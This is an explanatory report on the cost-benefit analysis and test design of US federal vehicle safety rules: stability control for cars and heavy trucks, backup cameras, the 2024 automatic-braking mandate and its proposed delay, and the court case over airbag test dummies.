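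NHTSA also considered requiring stability control only on light trucks, which roll over more easily and seemed to benefit more. Including cars would cost $0.38 to $0.50 million per equivalent life saved, somewhat more than the average for the whole rule. But it would save another 945 people a year and add $3.7 to $4.7 billion in net benefits, so NHTSA kept cars in the rule.

### Early and late mandates

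Because NHTSA used carmakers' plans as its baseline, it credited the rule with only a little over a quarter of the 5,319 to 9,611 lives a year that it expected stability control to save. A rough calculation shows how much the baseline affects the cost per death prevented. If no vehicle had either anti-lock brakes or stability control, and a mandate had to supply both, equipping 17 million vehicles a year at $479 each would cost about $8.1 billion. Dividing that by the full 5,319 to 9,611 lives gives $0.85 to $1.5 million per death prevented, before counting injuries or any savings. The same calculation for the actual rule gives $0.39 to $0.64 million, less than half as much.

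Anti-lock brakes account for most of the difference, at $6.3 billion of the $8.1 billion. If every vehicle had already had anti-lock brakes and none had stability control, the cost would have been $1.9 billion, or $0.20 to $0.35 million per death prevented. A late mandate looks cheap partly because buyers have already paid for the most expensive component.

The early mandate still has the larger net benefit. At $3.75 million per death prevented, the lower forecast of 5,319 lives saved is worth about $20 billion, or roughly $12 billion after the cost of the equipment. The lower forecast for the actual rule leaves less than $5 billion after that cost. A regulator who looked only at cost per life saved would wait and forgo most of the net benefit.

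Kahane's *Cost per life saved by the federal motor vehicle safety standards* estimated that the main safety technologies on American cars and light trucks cost about $544,000 per life saved in 2002. That figure covers the whole cost of the equipment, so it is fairer to compare it with the variant than with the 2007 rule. By that comparison, stability control together with anti-lock brakes cost more per life saved than the average safety device, but was still well worth buying.

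The variant overstates the case for an early mandate, though. It uses 2005 prices, and the parts probably cost more in the 1990s. Its estimate of lives saved comes from cars that already had anti-lock brakes, which on their own seem to have made fatal run-off-road crashes more common. Most importantly, it assumes that carmakers would never have fitted the system voluntarily, when they were already doing so. A mandate in 2000 would have deserved credit only for the years by which it sped up adoption.

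Those years could still have mattered a great deal, because a car sold without stability control may stay on the road for two decades. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2008–2010* (2012) estimates that the system saved 863 lives in 2010, when most older vehicles still lacked it.

NHTSA's baseline may also have been too low. It assumed that voluntary adoption would stop at 71 percent. If adoption had been heading for 85 percent, the rule would have cost about half as much and saved about half as many lives, so the cost per life saved would hardly have changed. If adoption had been heading for 100 percent, the rule would have achieved nothing. Regulators therefore cannot tell from the cost per life saved whether a mandate is needed, because that depends on what companies would do without one.

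### Backup cameras

In 2014 NHTSA issued a rule that failed the same test by a wide margin. It requires new light vehicles to show the driver a zone 10 feet wide and 20 feet long directly behind them, which in practice means fitting a camera. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) put the cost at $43 to $45 for a vehicle with a suitable screen and $132 to $142 for one without.

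That is close to the $111 for stability control, but cameras can prevent far fewer deaths. Light vehicles backing up killed about 210 people a year. NHTSA expected cameras to prevent 58 to 69 of those deaths a year (28 to 33 percent) once every vehicle on the road had one, in about 2054.

Carmakers were already on course to fit cameras to 73 percent of new vehicles by 2018, so the rule would prevent only 13 to 15 deaths and 1,125 to 1,332 injuries a year. Equipping the other 27 percent would cost $546 to $620 million a year and bring $265 to $396 million in benefits, a shortfall of $161 to $315 million depending on the equipment and the discount rate. The net cost was $15.9 to $26.3 million per equivalent life. The Department of Transportation then valued a statistical life at about $9 million, which was well above the figure it had used for stability control but below the camera rule's net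 cost per equivalent life.

NHTSA suspected that some carmakers were adding cameras because they expected the rule. It therefore tried a second baseline, in which only 59 percent of vehicles would have had cameras without government pressure. Costs and benefits both rose by about half, so the ratio between them stayed about the same, but the amount by which costs exceeded benefits grew.

#### Why NHTSA required them anyway

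In 2002 a father reversing his SUV into the driveway killed his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen. A 2008 law named after the boy ordered NHTSA to expand the rear view that drivers must have. The law allowed mirrors, sensors, cameras or other technology but did not explain how to choose among them. In *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2019) calls this authority close to a blank check. He headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations while NHTSA was drafting the rule.

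NHTSA's 2010 proposal gave these estimates for cameras and sensors, as Sunstein reports them:

| | Annual cost | Annual benefit | Net cost per equivalent life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | $1.9–2.7 billion | $780–920 million | $11.8–19.7 million |
| Sensors | $0.3–1.2 billion | about $47 million | $95.5–192.3 million |

Mirrors would have cost about $600 million and had almost no effect. Cameras cost the least per life saved but had the largest net cost. Presidents since 1981 have told agencies to choose the option with the highest net benefit where the law allows it. By that standard, NHTSA should have required nothing or, if it had to act, chosen a cheap option with little effect.

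Sunstein encouraged NHTSA to look seriously at cameras, despite objections from some of the office's staff. Cameras were the only option that would prevent many deaths, the victims included very young children, and some benefits were hard to price. NHTSA's final rule relied on the wording of the law. In its tests, drivers with sensors mostly ignored the warning, or paused and then kept reversing. Drivers with extra mirrors failed to avoid the obstacle. NHTSA concluded that neither technology would meet Congress's requirements, which made cameras the cheapest lawful choice. Putting cameras only on light trucks would have cut the net cost by more than half, but NHTSA read the law as forbidding it to exempt cars.

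The law also set a deadline of February 2011, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Finalizes Rule Requiring New Vehicles to Possess Rear Visibility Technology*, and NHTSA missed it by three years. The Secretary of Transportation told Congress in June 2013 that the department wanted to study more real crashes. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reports that the agency then gave itself until January 2015, and that safety groups sued in September 2013 to get a rule within 90 days. NHTSA published the rule in April 2014, and full compliance began in May 2018. The rule's estimated cost and the number of lives left for it to save had both fallen since the proposal, the cost sharply, mainly because carmakers had kept adding cameras voluntarily.

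#### The benefits without a price

NHTSA argued that its figures left out important benefits. Children under five made up 31 percent of those killed, and the driver was often a parent or another relative. The standard value of a life does not include the suffering of a parent who has killed their own child. The figures also left out the benefit of easier parking with a camera.

Sunstein thinks these arguments are sound but that NHTSA should have worked out how large the missing benefits needed to be. His own calculation starts from a shortfall of about $200 million. If easier driving is worth $20 a year per car to the owners of eight million cars, that adds $160 million. Valuing a young child's life at $18 million adds another $45 million, which is enough to close the gap.

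This calculation is less precise than it looks. The rule would equip about 4.3 million vehicles a year, not eight million, although each camera would remain useful long after the first year. Dividing NHTSA's shortfall by 4.3 million is simpler. By that measure, the rule breaks even if the unpriced benefits are worth $37 to $73 over the life of each vehicle, which seems a modest amount.

But if drivers value easier parking that much, it is not obvious why the government should make them buy a camera. Sunstein answers that a camera is an "experience good", meaning people cannot tell what it is worth until they have used one. In an online survey of 403 Americans, about 56 percent would want at least $300 to buy a car without a camera. Fewer than 6 percent would accept $50 or less, and almost none of them owned a car with a camera.

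The dollar amounts are probably too high, because people usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The contrast between owners and non-owners fits Sunstein's theory, but it would also appear if people who like cameras were more likely to buy them. Sunstein accepts that most experience goods should not be compulsory.

#### What happened on the road

NHTSA had to estimate how well reversing cameras work largely from experiments with drivers. Later studies of real crashes suggest that its estimate was roughly right. *Real-world evaluation of the effectiveness of reversing camera and parking sensor technologies* (2017) covers 3,172 pedestrian injuries in New Zealand and four Australian states. The odds that a reversing vehicle had caused the injury were 41 percent lower for vehicles with a camera than for those with neither a camera nor sensors. The 95 percent confidence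 interval is 12 to 61 percent, which includes NHTSA's estimate of 28 to 33 percent. The data cover only public roads and leave out driveways, where many of these injuries happen.

*Effects of rearview cameras and rear parking sensors on police-reported backing crashes* (Cicchino, 2017) compared vehicles with cameras in 22 American states with vehicles of the same model whose buyers had not chosen the camera. Cameras reduced backing crashes by 17 percent. This figure covers all police-reported backing crashes, so it is consistent with the larger effect on injured pedestrians.

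Neither result raises the estimated benefits above the cost. Even if cameras prevent 41 percent of these injuries, scaling up NHTSA's benefit estimate in proportion gives about $500 million a year, which is still below the lowest cost estimate.

Contemporary Pediatrics' *Backup camera mandate linked to fewer severe pediatric backover injuries* (2025) describes a study of children under five with a more dramatic result. One trauma centre treated an average of 7.2 children a year for backover injuries before May 2018 and 2.7 a year afterwards, a fall of about 62 percent. The mandate cannot explain a fall that large, because it added cameras to perhaps a quarter of new vehicles, older vehicles without them remained on the road, and a camera prevents well under half of such injuries. The study had only 71 patients and no comparison group, so voluntary adoption of cameras, chance or a change in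 where ambulances took children could all have contributed.

### Stability control for heavy trucks

In 2015 NHTSA extended the stability-control mandate to truck tractors and certain large buses weighing more than 26,000 pounds. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems for Heavy Vehicles* uses a 2018 baseline in which 34 percent of new tractors and 80 percent of new buses would have had the system without a rule. Another 21 percent of tractors would have had roll stability control, a simpler system that slows a vehicle to stop it tipping over but cannot correct a skid.

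A full system cost $585 for a tractor, and upgrading from the simpler system cost $194. Of the 150,000 new tractors each year, about 67,000 would need the full system and 32,000 the upgrade. Adding a few hundred buses at $269 each gives NHTSA's total of $45.6 million a year. The agency expected the rule to prevent 40 to 49 deaths and 505 to 649 injuries.

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, had criticised the proposal for this rule. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems for Heavy Vehicles* gave NHTSA's analysis 33 points out of 60. It objected that NHTSA had presented a cost-effectiveness analysis as a benefit-cost analysis. A cost-effectiveness analysis gives the cost of each life saved without showing that the benefits exceed the costs.

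In the final rule, NHTSA estimated annual benefits of $458 to $571 million at a 3 percent discount rate, or $412 to $525 million after subtracting the cost of the equipment. At a 7 percent rate, the estimated net benefit was $312 to $401 million.

Still, the objection has some merit. About 93 percent of those benefits come from the value placed on lives and injuries. The economic savings, such as avoided damage and delays, are $33 to $42 million at the 3 percent rate, slightly less than the equipment costs. Someone who rejected the value of a statistical life would be left comparing a small net cost with the number of lives saved, which is a cost-effectiveness analysis.

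For this rule, though, the distinction makes no practical difference. The net cost is $0.1 to $0.6 million per equivalent life, so the rule's benefits exceed its costs at any value of a life above that range. The value NHTSA chose affects only the size of the net benefit. The choice of value mattered a great deal for the camera rule, where the cost per life was above the official value.

NHTSA's comparison of alternatives also shows why it needed both kinds of analysis. Requiring only roll stability control would have cost less overall and slightly less per life saved. But it prevents fewer rollovers and far fewer skids, so its net benefit was much lower, and NHTSA chose the full system.

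The Mercatus Center had a stronger argument when it asked why the government needed to intervene. Trucking companies can be sued after a crash, so they have a reason to buy equipment that prevents crashes, and carmakers had adopted stability control quickly without a mandate. NHTSA's projections suggest that adoption was slower in trucks. It had expected about 26 percent of new tractors to have the system from 2012, and by the final rule it expected only 34 percent in 2018. This is probably because the truck's owner pays the $585, while many of the benefits go to other people on the road. Lawsuits should correct some of that imbalance, but the slow uptake suggests they did not correct enough.

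## Judging whether the technology is ready

Every estimate of a rule's costs and benefits assumes that carmakers can supply a working device by the deadline. Regulators can check that assumption before they issue the rule, mostly with evidence that already exists. The share of new vehicles with the device shows whether factories can build it in large numbers, and track tests of those vehicles show how many would already pass. Carmakers' production plans show how quickly adoption will rise without a rule. Complaints, recalls and investigations show whether the device causes trouble in ordinary use, such as braking when nothing is in the way.

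In 2007 all of this evidence supported a stability-control mandate. Automatic emergency braking is now on a much larger share of new cars than stability control was then. But carmakers have challenged the federal standard for it as impracticable, and NHTSA has proposed delaying the deadline from 2029 to 2031.

### Stability control in 2007

The share of new light vehicles with stability control had nearly tripled in three years, to 29 percent in 2006, and carmakers planned to reach 71 percent by 2011. Most systems on sale were close to meeting the proposed standard, partly because NHTSA had modelled it on vehicles from 2005 and 2006. Carmakers told NHTSA that most of their systems would largely meet the performance requirements, which the agency checks with a sharp swerve at 50 mph. The systems lacked the standard dashboard symbols and controls, which would take longer to add.

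One member of the public suggested a trial period in which NHTSA would set specifications for stability-control systems without requiring carmakers to install them. In effect, such a trial had already taken place. The agency replied that millions of vehicles already had stability control and that it knew of no significant operational problems, and carmakers and their suppliers had reported none.

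NHTSA had proposed a phase-in that required 30 percent of each carmaker's vehicles to comply in the first year, 60 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third. After seeing the product plans of six carmakers, it raised these shares to 55, 75 and 95 percent. The table compares both schedules with a rough estimate of adoption without the mandate, which assumes equal yearly increases from 2006 to 2011.

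| Year beginning | Proposed rule | Final rule | Carmakers' plans (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 30% | 55% | 54% |
| September 2009 | 60% | 75% | 63% |
| September 2010 | 90% | 95% | 71% |

On this estimate, the proposed schedule would have required less than the industry already planned in each of the first two years. The final schedule matched those plans in the first year and exceeded them in the second. However, the plans are industry averages and the rule applied to each carmaker separately, so even the proposed schedule would have put pressure on a company that was far behind.

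Starting in June 2007, carmakers could earn credits for compliant vehicles beyond the required share. Suppose a company builds 100,000 vehicles a year and equips 65,000 of them in the first year of the phase-in, when it needs only 55,000. It can count the extra 10,000 towards the 75,000 it needs in the second year. Credits rewarded early adoption and gave companies some flexibility to add the system when they redesigned a model, but companies could not use them to postpone the final deadline of September 2011.

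The requirements for dashboard symbols and controls could have undermined this arrangement, because a vehicle with good stability control but the wrong warning symbol would have earned no credit, and carmakers needed the credits to keep up with the faster schedule. NHTSA postponed these requirements until the end of the phase-in because it calculated that getting stability control into vehicles early would do far more good than making dashboards uniform. It also exempted companies from the phase-in if they made fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year for the American market, but they still had to comply by September 2011.

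### The 2016 pledge on automatic braking

Stability control mainly has to measure what the car itself is doing. Automatic emergency braking has to work out what is in front of the car and whether a collision is coming, which is harder and leaves more room for error. Its sensors measure the distance to an object ahead and how quickly the gap is closing. If a crash looks imminent, the system warns the driver. It brakes if the driver does nothing, and adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

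In March 2016, NHTSA and IIHS announced that 20 carmakers, accounting for more than 99 percent of the American market, had promised to make automatic braking standard. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), the companies agreed to equip at least 95 percent of their vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and at least 95 percent of those weighing up to 10,000 pounds by 2026.

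They promised modest performance. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could therefore pass by slowing from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the target. This is still useful because the energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so the car would lose 64 percent of that energy, compared with only 30 percent if it slowed by 10 mph from 62 mph.

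The carmakers kept their promise. All 20 met the target for lighter vehicles several years ago. On 2 December 2026, IIHS announced that Stellantis, the last of the five companies that sell heavier models, had reported fitting the system to all its heavier models in the year to August.

Automatic braking also prevents crashes on real roads. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) cites IIHS estimates that vehicles with automatic braking have 50 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes, and that systems able to detect pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent.

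However, halving rear-end crashes would reduce road deaths by much less than half, because these crashes made up about a third of all police-reported crashes in 2019 but only 7 percent of fatal ones. The fatal ones also tend to happen on fast roads. Of the 1,798 fatal rear-end crashes that year in which the front of a car or light truck hit another vehicle, 684 were on roads with a speed limit of at least 65 mph, and only 16 were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less. Speed limits are only a rough guide to impact speed, because the vehicle in front may also be moving, but NHTSA concluded that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur at speeds above those in the pledge's tests.

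The pledge worked well as a way to spread a device. Stability control and backup cameras reached only about 70 percent of new vehicles while NHTSA was promoting them through its ratings programme. Automatic braking reached about 90 percent of vehicles made in 2022, seven years before the federal deadline. The pledge probably accounts for only part of that 90 percent, because some carmakers would have fitted automatic braking without it.

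The carmakers' pledge did much less to improve the performance of automatic braking. Only about 65 percent of new vehicles in 2022 met the automatic-braking test in NHTSA's ratings programme, and roughly a quarter had a system that did not meet it. The carmakers had promised systems that would slow a car a little at low speed, and the pledge gave them no reason to do more.

Many did more anyway, and IIHS attributes this partly to its own ratings. IIHS began testing pedestrian detection in 2019 and later added tests at night. In 2024 it replaced its original vehicle test with one run at higher speeds that also uses a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. But ratings work by influencing buyers, and NHTSA doubted that buyers would demand a system that protects pedestrians as strongly as one that protects people in the car.

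### What the 2024 rule requires

In 2021 Congress ordered a rule requiring automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA issued it in May 2024, and its requirements go far beyond the pledge:

- The system must warn the driver and brake for a vehicle ahead at any speed from about 6 to 90 mph, and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph.
- In track tests at up to 62 mph, the car must not touch the vehicle in front. It must also avoid a pedestrian dummy, in daylight and in the dark.
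- The car must pass two tests in which it should not brake hard, because there is no real danger.
- The system must tell the driver when a fault or a blocked sensor stops it from working to the standard.

The system must operate at 90 mph, but no test checks whether it can prevent a crash at that speed. The car also does not have to stop by itself from 62 mph. In NHTSA's proposal, that speed applied to tests in which the driver also brakes, and tests without any help from the driver went up to 50 mph.

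NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. That is about $23 per vehicle, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a summary by the audit office of Congress. The cost per equivalent life saved is $550,000 to $680,000, far below the $11.6 million at which the Department of Transportation now values a life. The rule therefore passes a cost-benefit test, unlike the requirement for backup cameras.

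NHTSA estimated a low cost because it assumed that most cars already had the necessary hardware. Every vehicle would need better software, at about $18 each, but only 5 percent would need a second sensor, a radar, at about $93 for each of those vehicles. The agency first assumed that software alone would be enough and added the radars after carmakers objected. The cost estimate therefore depends on how mature the agency judged the technology to be.

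The rule's benefits could still exceed its costs even if that judgment is badly wrong. If half of all new vehicles needed the extra radar, the annual cost would rise to about $1 billion, while NHTSA estimated the benefits at $6.2 to $7.6 billion. The greater risk is that some cars could not pass even with the radar.

### How close existing cars came

NHTSA wrote in the rule that automatic braking had "reached a level of maturity" that made it ready to mandate. Six months later, in its reply to the carmakers' objections in the Federal Register (2024), it acknowledged that the rule was technology-forcing. Both statements can be true, because carmakers were building automatic braking systems by the million and the systems were preventing crashes, but none on sale yet performed as well as NHTSA wanted.

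No vehicle in the agency's 2020 research met all the requirements. The best vehicle in its 2023 tests came very close, avoiding a collision in every test but one. In that test, the car ahead brakes while both cars are travelling at 50 mph, 12 metres (about half a second) apart. The test car hit it in three of five runs, each time at about 3 mph or less. The test car cost less than the average new car, which suggests that good performance does not need expensive equipment.

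NHTSA counted this vehicle as able to meet the standard, but it would have failed under the rule as written, which treats any contact as a failure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, made the same point when it petitioned the agency to reconsider.

The carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to about 6 mph, which would have let this vehicle pass every test. They also asked for repeated attempts, so that a car could pass by avoiding the target in, for example, five out of seven runs.

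The second request would have made a large difference too. Suppose a car avoids the target 90 percent of the time and has to pass ten tests. With one run per test, its chance of passing all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If each test required only five successes in seven runs, the chance would be about 77 percent. NHTSA refused both requests. Its strictness forces carmakers to build in a margin of safety, which is reasonable for a device that gets only one attempt on the road, but it also means that a car that usually avoids the target may not meet the standard.

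The agency cited IIHS tests as evidence that cars would improve in time. In these tests, cars approached a stationary vehicle at 43.5 mph. The share of models that avoided hitting it in every run rose from 10 percent for 2023 models to 56 percent for 2024 models. This is impressive progress for one year, but the tests covered a single daytime-style scenario at a moderate speed, so they are weak evidence about how soon every new car could pass the hardest tests, including those with pedestrians in the dark.

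NHTSA had allowed for some of this uncertainty. Its 2023 proposal gave carmakers three years to comply with most of the rule and four years for some of the pedestrian tests in the dark. The final rule gave them five years for everything, because the agency accepted that the technology needed more time to mature.

### Braking when there is no danger

A car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind, which is the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent. The carmakers argued that the no-contact requirement would make such false positives more common. To avoid a collision at a higher speed, a system has to begin braking earlier, when a collision is less certain.

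Simple physics supports the carmakers on the timing. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it must start braking v/2a seconds before it would otherwise hit a stationary object. With hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, that is 0.7 seconds at 25 mph and 1.4 seconds at 50 mph. In the extra 0.7 seconds, a pedestrian might step back or a driver might steer around the obstacle. Toyota argued that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do, and Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians.

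The Alliance also submitted a simulation of a test in which a pedestrian emerges from behind other vehicles. A car has to respond within 0.35 seconds to pass the test, which the Alliance said was faster than a driver following behind could react. NHTSA answered that a driver who keeps a safe distance could still stop.

The carmakers had no data showing that needless braking would increase, and NHTSA acknowledged in the Federal Register that it had too little data to estimate how often this would happen. The agency assumed that the rate would be the same as in existing cars. It argued that this assumption was unlikely to change the result, because it expected the rule's benefits to be 17 to 21 times its costs. On those figures, needless braking would have to cancel about 94 percent of the benefits before the costs exceeded what remained.

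Existing automatic emergency braking systems sometimes brake for no reason. NHTSA cites a 2021 Tesla recall over unexpected braking and four investigations it opened in 2023 and 2024. In 2007, the agency had found no comparable problem with stability control. These cases do not show how often unexpected braking happens, and with so many equipped cars on the road, even a rare fault will produce complaints.

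Public rejection may be a bigger risk than extra crashes. The rule bars carmakers from installing a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off. Drivers disliked the seat-belt interlock so much that Congress banned it in 1974, and a car that brakes unexpectedly on a motorway would annoy drivers more.

### The proposed delay

NHTSA clarified some details of the rule in November 2024 but rejected the carmakers' main requests. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation took the dispute to the federal appeals court in Washington (*Petition for Review*, 2025). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that the case was on hold in 2026 and that the Department of Transportation told the court in March that it was preparing to extend the deadline.

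NHTSA (2025) postponed changes to its ratings programme by one model year. The agency had planned to update the programme's tests of automatic braking and add tests of pedestrian braking for 2026 models. The delay probably weakened carmakers' incentive to improve their systems before the mandate.

On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed the two-year extension. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its announcement, NHTSA mentioned problems in preliminary tests of 2025 models but gave no figures, so readers can't judge how many vehicles fall short or by how much. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA issues a final rule changing it.

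The agency is also asking for data on false positives, which it lacked in 2024. It proposes a procedure for checking that a system can detect its own faults, something it refused to add when carmakers requested it two years earlier.

Safety advocates oppose the extension. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026), the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls it an unnecessary delay that endangers road users. Chase points out that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of automatic braking. Chase also finds it hard to understand why the government would delay this rule while speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which use automatic braking themselves.

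The 90 percent figure includes cars whose device can only slow them a little at low speed, so it does not address NHTSA's concern. The comparison with self-driving cars is stronger, but those cars have far more elaborate sensors, and the rule also has to work on the cheapest new car. The best argument against the delay is that a moderately priced car almost passed in 2023. If its maker could come that close without trying to meet the standard, it is hard to see why others could not do the same in six years.

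NHTSA estimates that the rule would save 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay could lead to about 720 more deaths over time. The number would be lower if carmakers keep improving their systems voluntarily, or if many would have missed the 2029 deadline anyway.

NHTSA could reduce that cost by phasing in the required performance, much as it phased in stability control. The 2023 proposal phased in only the pedestrian tests in the dark, by allowing an extra year for them, and the final rule replaced this with a single deadline. The agency could instead first require cars traveling at 43.5 mph to avoid a stationary vehicle, which more than half of the 2024 models in the IIHS tests could already do, and leave the tests at the highest speeds and in the lowest light until 2031.

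## Writing the requirement and its test

A vehicle rule needs to specify what carmakers must build and include a test of whether they have built it. For stability control, NHTSA had a good test for cars spinning out but none for cars ploughing straight on in a turn, so it combined the test with a list of required equipment. For airbags, it wrote a crash test and let carmakers choose the equipment. Passing that test required forceful airbags, some of which killed children and small adults in minor crashes in the 1990s.

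### Defining stability control

NHTSA based its definition on one that the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a professional body, had already published. A system qualifies only if it:

- can brake each of the four wheels separately to turn the vehicle
- has a computer that keeps adjusting the braking to limit both spinning and ploughing out
- measures the yaw rate and estimates the sideslip, which is the angle between where the car is pointing and where it is going
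- monitors the driver's steering
- can cut engine power
- works at every forward speed above 9.3 mph.

The proposal had not required stability control to adjust engine power. Safety groups objected that NHTSA's estimate of the benefits came from cars that had this feature, and the agency added it to the requirement. The groups also wanted active steering, in which a computer adjusts the angle of the wheels, and brake assist, which brakes fully when a driver stamps on the pedal. NHTSA refused because neither could explain the drop in crashes. None of the cars in its study had active steering, and the cars without stability control also had brake assist.

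NHTSA did not think a test alone would be enough. A carmaker could tune a car without stability control to pass a test built on one swerve, and the car might still spin on a wet bend. Carmakers develop these systems over weeks of driving in hundreds of conditions, many on ice or wet surfaces that nobody can reproduce exactly.

NHTSA cited a precedent for this kind of evasion. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled with the US government over engines that met emission limits in the laboratory but not on the highway. This is weaker support for an equipment list than it seems, because a list would not have caught engines whose controls worked and then switched off. NHTSA's better argument was that a carmaker that has already paid for the sensors and valves gains almost nothing by programming the system to work only during the test.

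### The swerve test

In NHTSA's test, a machine steers the car because a human driver's swerves vary from one run to the next. With the car at a steady 50 mph, the machine first turns the steering wheel slowly to find the angle, called A in the rule, that produces a sideways acceleration of 0.3 g, or 30 percent of gravity.

The car then coasts at 50 mph while the machine steers one way, turns the wheel to the other side, holds it there for half a second and straightens it. The swerve takes about two seconds. The first run uses an angle of 1.5 times A, and each later run adds half of A until the angle reaches 270 to 300 degrees. If A is 30 degrees, the first run turns the wheel 45 degrees and the sixteenth and last run turns it 270 degrees. The machine then repeats the series, starting in the other direction.

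This manoeuvre makes most vehicles without stability control spin. To pass, a car must have a yaw rate (its speed of rotation) no more than 35 percent of the peak it reached after the steering reversed, measured one second after the wheel is straight. At 1.75 seconds, the limit is 20 percent. A car that peaked at 40 degrees per second must therefore slow to 14 after one second and 8 after 1.75 seconds.

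A car that barely responded to the steering wheel would pass easily but be dangerous to drive, so the rule also requires a minimum response. In runs at five times A or more, the car must have moved at least 6 feet sideways 1.07 seconds after the steering begins, or 5 feet if its weight rating is above 7,716 pounds.

Carmakers thought this requirement, as proposed, left them too little margin. None of the 62 vehicles that they and NHTSA had tested failed it, but results varied with the track, the temperature and the run, and carmakers have to be sure of passing even in unfavorable conditions. The proposal also applied the minimum distance to any run in which the steering wheel was turned 180 degrees or more. That was harder on big pickups, whose front wheels turn less for the same movement of the steering wheel. NHTSA fixed this by defining the steering threshold as a multiple of A and shortening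 the minimum distance for heavy vehicles.

The rule also specifies the grip of the pavement, the range of air temperatures and the maximum wind speed. Before the swerves, the tester has to warm the brakes with a fixed series of stops and the tyres with laps of a 100-foot circle. These controls make it likely that NHTSA and a carmaker will get the same result from the same model.

The test sets a minimum and does not identify the best systems. Consumers Union, which had tested 179 vehicles with stability control since 1998, found that the systems varied widely and thought the standard should follow the best of them. NHTSA replied that it knew of no better test and that its own test showed a clear difference between the same car with the system on and off. Only one new vehicle in NHTSA's research failed the limits on spinning, and it had the most advanced technology, including active steering.

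### Why NHTSA could not test for ploughing out

To correct ploughing, stability control tightens the turn, which increases the sideways force on the vehicle and could tip over a tall SUV on dry pavement. Many carmakers had therefore programmed their SUVs not to make this correction on dry roads. NHTSA knew of no vehicle that had rolled over because of one, but it did not want a test that would force carmakers to abandon a sensible precaution.

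That left slippery surfaces, which are hard to keep constant. The grip of wet asphalt changes with the wind, the sun and the time between runs, and the sealant that makes it slick wears off. Wet basalt tiles are more durable but almost as slippery as ice, so a carmaker that tuned its system for them might make it too aggressive for ordinary wet roads. NHTSA knew of only one basalt pad big enough, at a General Motors proving ground, and a new one would cost millions of dollars.

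Even on a good surface, a pass would be hard to define. It is easy to measure whether a car has stopped spinning, because its yaw rate falls to near zero. But when there is too little grip for the turn, the best any system can do is a controlled drift towards the outside of the bend, which is very hard to distinguish from ploughing out using instruments.

NHTSA considered three ways forward:

- It could delay the whole rule until it had a test. It expected a full test to take at least five years to develop.
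- It could issue the rule without any requirement on ploughing out and add one later. Carmakers would then have been free to remove a feature that probably accounted for some of the measured benefit.
- It could require the feature without a test, by listing the necessary components and asking for documents that explain how the software uses them.

A five-year delay could have led to about 7,700 to 12,700 more deaths, assuming that voluntary adoption stopped at 71 percent. This estimate uses NHTSA's forecast of lives saved per year, which is also roughly the number of lives that one year's new vehicles would save over their lifetimes.

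NHTSA chose to require the components and the documents. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, said the requirement was unenforceable without a performance test. The agency answered that the required parts were objective enough, and deleted the words "when appropriate" from its description of when the system must act.

The campaigners had a point, because documents show what a carmaker designed the software to do but not how well it works. NHTSA accepted that risk because every system it had studied already corrected ploughing, and carmakers had little reason to remove the feature. The same documents would have been much weaker evidence for a less mature technology.

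### The warning light and the off switch

Stability control can fail without the driver noticing, so the rule requires a dashboard light that comes on when there is a fault and stays on until someone fixes the fault. To check the light, a tester disconnects a component and drives at about 30 mph, turning at least once in each direction. The light must come on within two minutes, and again when the tester stops, waits five minutes and restarts the engine.

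Carmakers may also fit a switch that weakens the system or turns it off. A driver stuck in deep snow may need to spin the wheels, but stability control can register the spinning as speed and intervene. NHTSA also worried that without a switch, some drivers would disable the system permanently. When the driver switches the system off, a second light shows that it is off. The system comes back on the next time the driver starts the car, except in some low-speed off-road modes selected with a mechanical lever.

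Consumers Union wanted stability control to come back on automatically at 25 mph, because a driver who had switched it off to escape a snowdrift might forget to turn it back on. NHTSA let carmakers do this but did not require it. Turning the system back on at a set speed would have suited drivers stuck in snowdrifts, but not those using snow chains or driving on race tracks, which were the agency's other reasons for allowing an off switch.

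### Airbags and the crash-test dummy

In July 1969, NHTSA first proposed requiring airbags in new cars by January 1972, under the title "Inflatable Occupant Restraint Systems". It soon changed the proposal into a performance requirement for protection that works automatically. By the end of 1972 it had issued 24 notices and moved the final deadline to August 1975.

The carmakers' court challenge succeeded because of the test dummy. The Sixth Circuit found faults in the specifications for the dummy's neck, chest and head, so two dummies that met them could give different readings in the same crash. SAE had written the specifications for a research tool, and its subcommittee considered them a guide, not a rigid standard. NHTSA had kept them because they were the best available.

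The court said that NHTSA could require carmakers to invent a safety device, but could not also require them to invent the instrument for measuring it. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, warned against throwing out a safety standard over its test procedure. The judges answered that the injury limits and the test are central to a performance standard, and the hardware is secondary. One judge dissented on this point, arguing that manufacturers could work out precise measurements as they developed the technology.

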